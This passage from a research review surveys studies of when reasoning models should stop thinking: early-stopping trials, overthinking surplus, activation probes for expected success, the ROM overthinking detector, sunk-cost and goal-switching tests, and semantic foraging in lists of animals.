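In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) got a different result from a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 387 questions, nearly all grade-school word problems. Vitenko asked the model for its current answer at each paragraph break and counted the answer as settled once four in a row agreed, which typically took about 540 tokens. Vitenko then compared stopping at that point with continuing from the same text. The settled answer was correct 39.5% of the time. When the thinking was closed and the model wrote an answer, it was correct 49.4% of the time, probably because the written answers contained some further working, as Ehab and colleagues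 saw in other models. When the model continued thinking as usual, it was correct 53.2% of the time and used another 2,388 tokens on average.

Closing the thinking therefore lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points before rounding, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 7.3. Because the stopped and continued runs share the same text up to that point, this is close to a direct measurement of the net value of continuing. Continuing added 0.039 right answers for every 2,388 tokens, so it was worthwhile on average if a right answer was worth more than about 61,000 tokens. When the settled answer was wrong, closing the thinking lowered accuracy by more, 7.1 points.

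Much of the later thinking was still inefficient. When Vitenko steered the model away from starting new checks, it used only 588 further tokens and was right 53.0% of the time (plus or minus about three points). Continuing can thus be worthwhile even when the model wastes some of the extra tokens.

### Stopping with the answer key

The two studies used different models and problems, but they appear to conflict mainly because Jayabahu and Adeleke used the correct answers to decide when the model knew enough. They tracked the probability of the correct answer, or cut the thinking short and checked whether the resulting answer was correct. A model cannot apply these tests itself because it has no answer key, but it could in principle have applied Vitenko's rule, which used only the model's own answers.

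Having the answer key makes a large difference to how much early stopping appears to help. Suppose a model cannot tell which of two answers is right and switches between them at random, so that it is right half the time at each of four checkpoints, the last of which is the end. Someone with the key would find a right answer at one or more checkpoints on 94% of problems, although the model finishes with a right answer on only 50%. Later thinking would appear to have spoiled a right answer on the 44% of problems where the model was right earlier but wrong at the end, but no stopping rule available to the model could get more than 50% right.

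A real model's answers are not random, and some of the harm that Jayabahu and Adeleke measured may be genuine. But the balance of harm and benefit looks different when nobody selects the best moment. In 1,000 runs of Qwen3-1.7B on harder mathematics problems, Vitenko found 43,539 passages that began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", and asked for the model's answer before and after each one. The answer changed from wrong to right 769 times and from right to wrong 520 times.

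Nearly all the other passages left a right answer right (41%) or a wrong answer wrong (56%). Many of these moments may resemble the invented states A and C, where the model should stop because the work is either practically done or hopeless. Some probably don't, because a check that fails to correct an answer can still help the model correct it later.

### Surplus by model and task

The amount of surplus reasoning varies a great deal. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write 16 lines of reasoning for each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They cut each line of reasoning roughly every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers from every cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.0 points below that peak. Part of this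 drop is an artefact of using the answer key, again, to pick the highest of several noisy measurements as the peak.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had the smallest surplus, at 41.1% of its thinking, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 had the largest, at 74.4%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the gap was wider, with GPT-OSS-20B at 45.4% and the Qwen3 model at 92.0%.

A larger surplus did not mean a larger fall in accuracy. Averaged over the models, MATH-500 had the largest surplus of the four groups of questions, 78.8%, but accuracy fell only 1.8 points from its peak. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the surplus was 61.4% and accuracy fell 17.0 points. The MATH-500 surplus mostly wastes tokens, which training may have penalized little or not at all. A weak penalty on tokens cannot explain the fall on GPQA-Diamond, but these questions are multiple-choice, so a model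 that switches between options will sometimes choose the right one by luck and then leave it, which may account for part of the fall.

Two runs of the same model on the same question differed in surplus by an average of 20 percentage points. Guan and colleagues calculated how much accuracy would improve if someone who knew the answers chose when to stop. Full thinking gave an accuracy of 72%. The best token limit for each question would have raised it to about 76%, and the best stopping point for each run to about 81%. The best time to stop therefore depends on how the current run is going as well as on how hard the question is. The published methods they tested, including one that reads token probabilities during the run, fell short of both figures.

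### Keeping to a goal

A model that keeps thinking after it has reached an answer is failing to halt. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching, using a game from research on human persistence. The player fills a fishing net with crabs, octopuses or fish, but only one kind at a time. On each turn the game offers some amount of each animal. Taking the same kind again adds to the net, while taking another kind empties it first. Filling the net earns a point, and the player then starts a new one. The amounts offered drift and sometimes jump, so abandoning a partly filled net is often the better choice.

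The researchers searched over future moves to calculate how much better or worse it would be to abandon the net than to keep filling it. The indifference point is the advantage of abandoning the net at which a player is equally likely to abandon it or keep filling it. For an ideal player, this is zero. A positive value means the player persists too long, and a negative value means the player gives up too soon. Each model played 40 times.

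| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Took the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too few switches to measure | fewer than people | too few switches to measure |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, gave up too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. GPT-5 persisted longer than people did and filled about two fewer nets. When it switched, it picked the best alternative about as often as people did, so Molinaro and colleagues attribute the shortfall to its persistence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people, but the human data were public, so Gemini may have seen them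 in training.

This result is better evidence of sensitivity to value than any of the reasoning results. The appeal of the alternatives changed from turn to turn, so a player that switched on a fixed schedule would struggle to fill nearly as many nets as people do. But the game displays the offers as numbers, and no move ends it, so a model could weigh the offers well and still be unable to judge when to stop.

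Models persisted less selectively when they had to discover what worked. In the study's main task, the player repeatedly chooses one of six potions and guesses its recipe. People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right on only 7% of turns. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the task's structure, the model repeated its choice just as often but succeeded on 45% of turns, because it tested possible recipes more systematically.

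Molinaro and colleagues also had a later model, GPT-5.4, play the potion game through a web page, as people do. It tended to repeat the same goals and recipes whether or not they had worked. This resembles one kind of runaway agent, but the instructions set no penalty for wasted turns, and newer models may behave differently.

### Money already spent

One reason to persist too long is the sunk-cost fallacy, which means giving weight to resources already spent. The net value of continuing includes only future payoffs and costs, so a decision based on it should ignore past spending. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for this fallacy in gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. The model read short stories about a failing project and decided whether to continue. Some stories included a sentence about earlier investment, and the sunk-cost effect is the difference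 in how often the model continued with and without that sentence.

Bose tested twelve combinations of prompt, project and personality, with 160 responses for each. The prompt either named the psychological effect or presented the story as a routine task. The project was either a textbook case or an invented one that was less likely to be in the model's training data. Bose also gave the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one, or none. The effect was exactly zero in nine combinations and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others, compared with about 35 points in people.

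The model did respond to suggestion in a conformity test. When Bose named a famous conformity experiment in the prompt, it went along with a group's wrong answer in 83% of trials, compared with none when the prompt did not name the experiment. Naming the sunk-cost test had no such effect. Bose also cites Pagliaro's tests of eight models, in which sunk-cost effects were weak or negligible.

The stories made the decision easy, though, by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model could get every case right by following that statement, without comparing any values, and if it nearly always abandons the project, any effect of past investment would be hard to detect. The investment was also only a sentence in the prompt, so Bose's design does not test whether a long record of an agent's own work, such as two hundred steps spent on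 a repair, makes it persist.

The result is compatible with GPT-5's persistence in the fishing game. GPT-5 is a different model, and it had to infer from changing offers what Bose's stories stated outright. A player can also stay too long without committing the sunk-cost fallacy, because it expects the net to fill sooner than it will.

### Different causes of the same stopping time

Even perfectly timed stopping would not show that a model computes the net value of continuing. Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens on easy problems and 3,000 on hard ones. It may always solve the problem and then check the answer twice, which takes longer when the solution is longer. It may have learned from its training data how many tokens each kind of problem usually takes. Or it may estimate after each check whether another would be worth the extra tokens, and stop after two checks on both easy and hard problems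 because it estimates that a third would not be.

These explanations make different predictions only when an experimenter changes the conditions. If the penalty per token rises so much that only one check is worthwhile, a model that computes the value of continuing should drop the second check, while a model that follows a habit or a learned length should behave as before. If the model starts from a solution that already contains two checks, it should stop if it follows the habit or computes the value, but if it follows a learned length, it should continue until it has written the usual number of tokens.

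Training can make a model stop according to length. Jayabahu and Adeleke trained their model on shortened solutions and gave extra weight to the tokens at the end. One version's output was 13% shorter and its accuracy fell by 4 points. With heavier weighting, output was 49% shorter and accuracy fell by 24 points, with the largest losses on the hardest problems. They conclude that the model had learned to stop at around a certain length, whether or not it had the answer.

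Training can also change how much a model checks. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on correct solutions that steering had shortened. Without further steering, the new model wrote 33% fewer tokens on a mixed set of mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Passages of doubt fell from 21.5 to 1.7 per solution. On harder competition problems, it wrote only 16% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 4.5 points. This looks more like a change of habit than a better judgement of when checking helps, although training might also have lowered the model's estimate of how useful a check is.

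Vitenko came closest to changing the penalty for longer thinking, by prompting Qwen3-1.7B to solve problems concisely. The model wrote 37% fewer tokens on grade-school questions it already solved reliably and 32% fewer on the remaining, harder ones. The similar cuts suggest a general change of style. But accuracy on the harder questions rose by 2.6 points, so the omitted text apparently helped little there too, and a model that weighed the value of each step might have made the same cuts.

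## Probes that read expected success from activations

Stopping times alone cannot show whether a model uses an estimate of the value of further work to decide when to stop. Several teams have therefore examined model activations, mostly for a simpler quantity, the chance that the answer will be right.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a two-layer network as a probe on the residual stream from one layer of the model. After each token t of a response, the probe outputs V(t), the estimated chance of a right answer if the model continues in its usual way. V(t) is close to state value, which assumes good choices instead of usual ones.

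The training method, temporal-difference learning, compares each estimate with the one before it:

δ(t) = γV(t) − V(t−1)

The difference δ(t) is the temporal-difference error. After the last token, T, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so the error is r − V(T), where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the squares of these errors. If γ is 1, the last three estimates are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and the answer is wrong, then the errors are +0.2, −0.4 and −0.3.

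The discount factor γ could in principle penalize continuing, but Xu and colleagues set it to 0.99999, so another 1,000 tokens reduce the value of a correct answer by only 1%. The probe therefore learns expected success with almost no penalty for length.

Xu and colleagues then tested how many of the residual stream's coordinates the probe needs. They ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUROC stayed roughly the same even after they removed 99%, which leaves about 36 of the 3,584 coordinates in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

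### Expected success or a hard question

Xu and colleagues chose temporal-difference training partly because a probe fitted directly to final results can rely on fixed properties of the question. But they measure their main AUROC scores before the first token of the response, when the activations depend only on the prompt, so the probe can use only properties of the question.

Some of those properties are very simple, such as the length of the question. Across four models and two sets of questions, question length alone had an average AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the value neurons. With the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value neurons on both sets, scoring 0.77 against 0.71 on MATH-500. The value neurons clearly beat the confidence the models stated when asked, which averaged 0.52.

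The AUROC was mostly above 0.8 at the last token of the response, but by then the model has already stopped. A stop signal has to work while the model is still generating, and it must distinguish a run that is going well from one on the same question that is going badly. A good test would compare the probe's estimates halfway through several runs on one question, since Guan and colleagues found that such runs can differ widely in when they should stop.

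### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model uses the value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. They used a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, which solves 75.2% of MATH-500 with no neurons zeroed. For comparison, they zeroed the same share of neurons chosen at random, and neurons chosen by a similar probe trained to predict the next token. They also used Wanda, a method for shrinking networks that ranks weights by their own size and the size of the activations they act on.

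| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The damage is far greater than losing value information alone would explain. An otherwise intact model that could no longer estimate its chance of success might check too much or give up too early, but it should still be able to do algebra. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the zeroed coordinates also carry something the later layers need for reasoning.

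One possible explanation is the size of the value neurons' activations. In most transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than the rest, so zeroing them removes more of the vector. A random 1% will consist mostly of ordinary coordinates. Xu and colleagues added four controls based on known outliers, such as "rogue dimensions", the few coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between activations. Zeroing the rogue dimensions in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. But none of the controls matches each value neuron with another coordinate of similar average size. The team acknowledges that large activations remain a possible confound and calls its intervention results preliminary.

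Some evidence counts against this explanation. The next-token probe selected almost entirely different coordinates, which would be surprising if any probe picked the largest ones. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also left factual recall largely intact. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one set of recall questions and fell by 3.0 on another, but it fell by 40.2 on grade-school mathematics.

However, recall answers are short, so small errors have less chance to accumulate. If the damage spoiled one token in a hundred, 95% of five-token answers would have no spoiled tokens, but only 13% of 200-token solutions would. Also, removing the value neurons did the least harm on MATH-500 at layer 2, so the result may not hold for layer 5.

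Some of the value neurons persist through reinforcement learning. The original Qwen model and a version later trained this way share about 16 of every 36 coordinates in their top 1%, while chance would give fewer than one. This suggests that reinforcement learning did not create the value neurons, but it doesn't show what they do, because unusually large coordinates would probably also stay in the same places.

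### Responses to surprise

In animals, dopamine neurons become more active when an experience exceeds expectations and fall silent when it disappoints, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. Xu and colleagues looked for a counterpart in language models. They divided each response into paragraphs, had the model write several continuations from the end of each one, and used the share of continuations that reached the right answer as the value at that point. The change in value from one paragraph to the next gave a temporal-difference error, and a second probe learned to predict this error from the paragraph's average activations.

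The predictions of this "dopamine neurons" probe correlated only weakly with the measured errors. The average rank correlation across the layers of the seven-billion-parameter model was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. That figure covers only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. For all paragraphs that changed it by more than 0.1, the correlation was 0.15.

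The plots of single responses show one neuron in layer 5 that peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when it makes a mistake. These are a few chosen examples, and the team could have picked from thousands of neurons. To connect this neuron with the value neurons, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers. This shifted its peaks and dips, while zeroing a random 20% hardly did. The comparison has the same problem with activation size, and it removes far more than the 1% used in the main experiment.

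The probe's predictions were still useful for choosing between paragraphs. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidates for each next paragraph, then kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when choosing at random and 67.3% when using the model's own estimate that the candidate was correct. The activations therefore contain some information about whether a paragraph helped.

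Even a perfect measure of surprise would be a poor stop signal. In the invented state B, four more steps should turn a poor guess into a probable answer, while in the hopeless state C, more steps change nothing. If a model predicts both outcomes correctly, the temporal-difference error is about zero in both states, although the model should continue in B and stop in C. Excluding small changes from the data also removes most of the paragraphs in which a model repeats itself or rechecks a settled answer, where a stop signal would matter most.

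### Learning from rewards in a prompt

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal-difference errors inside Llama 3 70B as it played a game for points. In each round, the model chose left or right twice. The first choice led to one of two intermediate states and earned nothing, while the second earned points and ended the round. Earlier rounds stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them without any change to its weights.

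Demircan and colleagues compared the model's choices with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. It updates the estimate using the error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Q-learning described Llama's choices better than a version that counted only immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeated earlier choices. Llama thus seemed to take the second choice into account when making the first.

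The team trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers and searched for features that correlated with these quantities. A feature in layer 34 best matched the temporal-difference error, with a correlation of 0.58. When they set this one feature to zero, Llama earned fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the layer's least correlated feature did not have this effect. Multiplying the error feature by −10 also weakened the traces of Q-values and errors in later layers, which is consistent with those layers using it.

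A second task gave similar results. Llama predicted the moves of artificial agents learning to cross a five-by-five grid, and its predictions were better when the prompt gave the agents' true rewards than when the rewards were random. Zeroing four features that correlated with the error at 0.75 or more made its predictions worse, while zeroing the control features had little effect.

This is stronger causal evidence than the removal of the value neurons, because the changes were small and their effects were specific. The control features are a weak point, because a feature with almost no correlation to the error may rarely be active, and removing it would then do little regardless of what it represented. A better control would be a feature that is equally active on these prompts but tracks something else.

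Q-values are also closer to a stop signal than the chance of success is, because they compare actions. If stopping were one of the actions, the net value of continuing would be the value of the best way to continue minus the value of stopping. The grid task also subtracts a point for each move that does not reach the goal. But Demircan and colleagues never let the model quit, and they stated the rewards in the prompt. Their results leave open whether Llama forms comparable estimates while solving a mathematics problem, where no reward arrives along the way.

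### An early study of exploration

An earlier study examined something close to option value, another part of the net value of continuing, which is what a step is worth for the choices it opens up. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had language models play *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. They call an element's potential to produce further elements "empowerment". For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one. Their measure of "uncertainty" is high when a player has rarely tried an element.

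People discovered an average of 42 elements in 500 attempts. Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25, and its choices depended mainly on uncertainty and little on empowerment. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, discovered 177 and gave more weight to empowerment than people did.

Pan and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Llama and found that the correlation with uncertainty was strongest in layer 2 (0.73), while the correlation with empowerment was strongest in layer 72 (0.55). Activations in layer 1 already predicted which elements the model would choose. They suggest that the model chooses before it has processed empowerment, and so "thinks too fast".

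The order of the layers is weak evidence for this. Uncertainty depends only on how often an element appears in the record of past choices, so it is easier to compute than the element's future uses and may therefore appear earlier. Information in layer 72 can still affect the choice, because the model produces its output after layer 80. Zeroing the empowerment feature made Llama rely on empowerment even less, which implies that the choice was not complete by layer 72.

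Zeroing the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so Pan and colleagues could not measure its effect on exploration. As with the value neurons, removing something a model needs for the whole task reveals little about the quantity it was supposed to represent. The findings about layers also come from an older model without long reasoning, and o1's success shows that even then not all language models behaved like that model.

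The way researchers select features also affects what they find. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to numbers in 17 models. Ranking the neurons by linear correlation with the number finds only those whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number increases. A different criterion finds hundreds or thousands in every model that respond most to some number in the middle of the range. Ranking by linear correlation, as Pan and colleagues did in their search for value features, could miss a feature that is most active when continuing and stopping are worth about the same.

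### Ending reasoning when the answer looks right

Software can use correctness probes more directly by reading them during reasoning and stopping the model when its answer seems right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model's intermediate answers are correct. Stopping once the predicted probability was high enough reduced token use by about 24% without lowering accuracy.

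In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested the released version of that probe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Over five sets of questions, it cut token use by 12% and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.8% compared with 65.5%. On MATH-500 alone, it cut token use by 28%, but accuracy fell from 83.3% to 80.7%.

ROM aims to detect when further reasoning becomes redundant. For its training data, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to divide solutions into attempts and check each answer. They labelled everything up to the end of the first correct attempt as efficient and everything after it as overthinking. These labels require an answer key, but the finished detector doesn't use one.

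Before building the detector, the team tested whether this boundary is visible in the activations of Qwen3-8B. Using 61 responses, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the 20 tokens before the boundary from the 20 after it. The probe was right 85.9% of the time on held-out responses, with an AUROC of 0.93. A classifier given only each token's position was right 50.3% of the time, and one given only the words was right 63.4% of the time.

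Wang and colleagues also gave each response the boundary from a different response, a control similar to one a reviewer had proposed for the recordings from mouse striatum. Accuracy fell to 48.5%, so the probe was detecting something specific to each solution rather than a general drift over time. Correct and incorrect attempts often end in similar words, but the probe's average score was 0.80 after correct attempts and 0.36 after incorrect ones, so it was not responding only to phrases that announce an answer.

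Another model, QwQ, wrote all of these responses, and Qwen3-8B only read them. The result therefore shows that Qwen3-8B's activations indicate whether a solution it reads is correct, but not what happens in a model as it decides whether to continue its own work.

The full detector adds a small recurrent network, which combines evidence from successive tokens. When Wang and colleagues replaced this network with a linear classifier, accuracy on the training tokens fell from 96.1% to 62.5% and the detector rarely triggered. The recurrent network thus contains something like the running total in Bukwich and colleagues' model of foraging mice, but these results don't indicate that the language model itself keeps such a total.

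A detector trained on these labels can learn a shortcut. In 273 of the 284 original training responses, the first attempt was correct, so being on the second attempt was nearly as good a cue as having solved the problem. The team retrained the detector with added examples in which a wrong attempt comes before a right one. On 15 natural responses of this kind, the original detector cut off the reasoning before the first correct solution 67% of the time, compared with 13% for the retrained one.

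When the detector triggers, the software goes back to the end of a sentence or line and adds a prompt for the final answer. Across five models and five sets of questions, this shortened output by 28% to 77%, averaging 45%. Accuracy was at least as high as without the detector in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and question set. To test whether the choice of stopping point mattered, Wang and colleagues also cut the reasoning by similar amounts without regard to its content. On the two models they tested, cuts at a fixed proportion of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 15.0 points, and random cuts lowered it by 7.2 to 19.6 points.

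These savings come from stopping when the work is done, which is only one reason to stop. Another is that the problem is hopeless, but ROM never learned to recognise this because every response with a labelled boundary contained a correct solution. Across eight combinations of model and question set, there were 75 problems that the unmodified model never solved. In seven of the eight combinations, the detector triggered less often on these problems than on the others.

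### Solved, but still going

The probes in these studies mostly measure state value or the correctness of an answer. Neither correctly separates the three invented states, so neither is enough for a stop signal.

ROM's results give reason to doubt that correctness controls when a model stops. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,569 tokens without the detector and 2,412 with it, at almost the same accuracy. Long before the model stopped on its own, its activations therefore contained good evidence that the problem was solved. Perhaps this evidence does not affect when the model stops, or perhaps it does but the model has only a weak tendency to avoid extra tokens.

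Changing the cost of tokens could distinguish these explanations, but none of the studies did so while recording a probe's output, so sensitivity to costs and alternatives remains untested. The studies also mostly did not test whether probes could predict when the unmodified model would stop by itself. They tested whether probes could forecast a right answer or locate a good place to stop.

None of the studies tested control over stopping either. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy after removing neurons, while Demircan and colleagues and Pan and colleagues measured choices within a game. ROM does end the reasoning, but by cutting the text and adding a prompt, which would work even if the model didn't use the information the detector reads.

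Transfer is the only requirement with encouraging results. ROM, trained only on MATH-500, also worked on school mathematics, harder competition problems and science questions. Xu and colleagues' value probe, trained on MATH-500 with Llama 3.1 8B, scored an AUROC of 0.69 on grade-school problems, slightly above the 0.66 for question length. All of these tasks are single questions with checkable answers, a much narrower range than the work people give to agents.

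## Switching between categories when a model lists animals

Listing animals gives a model dozens of clear chances to switch from one line of work to another, while a mathematics problem gives it few. After each name, the model either adds another animal of the same kind or moves to a different kind, and a reader can see which it did. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) used such lists in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* to test whether language models switch as foragers do. They read the models' activations during the lists and also steered them.

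### Foraging in memory

Psychologists call the task of listing animals semantic fluency. People who name animals for three minutes tend to produce related ones in quick bursts, such as several pets, and pause before starting on another kind. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, treated each burst as a forager's visit to a patch of food. As someone uses up the pets that come to mind easily, the next one takes longer to find. The pause before a new burst corresponds to travel time between patches. The 141 students in the study typically switched when the time to find another animal had risen to their own average time per animal, as the marginal value theorem prescribes. Students who departed further from this rule named fewer animals.

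Researchers score a switch whenever an animal shares no category with the one before it, as in "cat, giraffe." An animal can belong to several categories, so "cat, dog, wolf" contains no switch, because cats and dogs are both pets and dogs and wolves are both canines.

Zemla, Gooding and Austerweil (2023), in *Evidence for optimal semantic search throughout adulthood*, measured how closely 527 adults followed the theorem. They used the time people spent on a cluster of related animals, the time they took to switch clusters, and a curve of how many animals they had named at each moment within a cluster. Switching took 5.9 seconds on average. Given that switching time and the curve, the best time to leave a cluster was after 6.9 seconds, and people left after 7.0. When the researchers shuffled the response times at random, the average gap between the actual and best leaving times was 2.0 seconds.

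Such good timing can arise without a decision to switch. *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging* (Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths, 2015) showed that a random walk, which steps from word to associated word without any plan, produces similar results if related animals lie close together in the network. Zemla and colleagues accept that people's lists may show clusters and switches even if no mechanism in the mind corresponds to them. The same may be true of language models, but researchers can look for the mechanism directly inside a model.

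### Lists written by models

*Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models* (Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) compared 681 human lists with 2,285 lists from Llama 3 models of four sizes. The models moved between categories in much the same pattern as people (a rank correlation of 0.70), but they switched at 40% of steps, compared with 55% for people.

Leckie and colleagues tested five open models with two to nine billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They prompted each model to list as many different animals as possible, using 100 random seeds and a 200-token limit. Gemma-2-9B named 36 animals on average and switched categories at 29% of steps. The other models switched at 32% to 54% of steps.

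All five models gave lower probabilities to animals that began a new category than to animals that continued the current one. This could reflect hesitation to switch, but it could also arise because the probability of switching is spread over more animals. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of switching, divided evenly among 30 animals, and a 40% chance of staying, divided evenly between two. Each animal in a new category then has a probability of 2%, and each in the current category has 20%, even though the model is more likely to switch than to stay.

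### Reading words from the middle layers

The team used the Jacobian lens to identify words the models were likely to produce before those words appeared in the output. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, it estimates which words the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

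A small change to the residual stream at one token, t, alters the last layer's output at that token and at later ones, t′. The Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each coordinate of the last layer changes for a small change in each coordinate of the middle layer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)]

where h is the residual stream at the middle layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J, which translates it into the last layer's terms, and then applies the model's usual final step:

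word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt would also reflect how the model uses the activation in that context.

In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared strongly in the lens just before the model named it. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

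The lens covers only words that are single tokens, so Leckie and colleagues matched longer animal names by their first token. Its readings are also mostly noise in about the first third of a model's layers. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians averaged. They show that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady from token to token and similar across contexts. It should therefore pick up a lasting theme such as "sea animals", but it might miss a signal that matters only at the comma before a switch.

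### Running out of animals

Leckie and colleagues used the lens to measure how much of a patch was left. At each step, they took the 25 highest-scoring words and counted the animals that belonged to the current category and were not yet in the list. For example, if a model is naming sea animals and the only unlisted ones among the 25 are "whale", "crab" and "squid", the supply is three. They did this for four models, leaving out Llama-3.2-3B because it had no ready-made lens.

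Switches became more likely as the supply fell, with correlations ranging from −0.31 to −0.50 across models and depths, though two of Qwen's were not statistically reliable. The supply also tends to fall as a model names more of a category, so the team compared the supply with a count of all the animals left in the category, which requires no access to the model's activations.

They divided each model's layers into five depth ranges. In Gemma-2-9B, the lens supply predicted switches better than the simple count in four of the five. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, it did so only in the deepest range, and in Qwen2.5-7B it did so in none.

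An advantage in the deepest layers is not very informative, because the lens mostly shows the word the model is about to write. If few sea animals are among the most likely next words, the model will probably write something else, so the supply is almost the same as the model's own prediction. Only Gemma-2-9B shows the more interesting result, where the supply in the middle layers predicts switching better than a count of the names left.

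A model could also switch more often as a category runs out, without any judgement that the category has run low. In an invented example, a model picks its next animal in proportion to a weight, which is how strongly that animal is associated with the last few. If five unsaid sea animals have a weight of 10 each and 50 other animals have a weight of 0.5 each, the chance of a switch is 25/75, or 33%. When only one sea animal is left, the chance rises to 25/35, or 71%, even though the model never compares the value of staying with the value of leaving.

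The experiment came closest to measuring the alternatives by tracking words for whole categories, such as "water" and "Africa". A category's word rose in the lens before the model switched to that category, but words for other categories also rose, then dropped at the switch. Leckie and colleagues suggest that the categories compete and that the winner suppresses the rest.

The evidence that the next category is selected before the switch is weak, however. In Gemma-2-9B, a category word was more active before switches into its own category than before other switches, but this difference was less than a tenth of the difference at the switch itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was reversed just before the switch. Much of the difference at the switch may reflect the new animal's name, which is in the text by then.

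The words in the lens affect what the model writes. Steering Gemma-2-9B towards the animals in a chosen category made the next animal belong to that category in up to 68% of trials, and steering it towards the category's name had the same effect in up to 45%. Because the steering determines which category the model is pushed towards, these results don't show whether the model has a separate signal for when to leave its current category.

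### A general direction for switching

To look for such a signal, the team recorded the residual stream at the token before each animal and at the animal itself. They reduced each recording to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish switches from continuations. They tested it on animal categories that were absent from its training data, so it could not succeed just by recognising particular categories.

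In Gemma-2-9B, the best AUROC was 0.87 at the animal's name and 0.72 just before it. The 0.72 is the relevant score for a decision to switch, because by the time the model processes the new name, the switch has already happened and the classifier only has to detect that the name is unlike the previous one.

That score may be closer to the best achievable than it looks, because the model picks each token partly at random. If the chance of a switch were 10% at half of the commas and 50% at the other half, a classifier that used these exact chances would have an AUROC of only 0.74.

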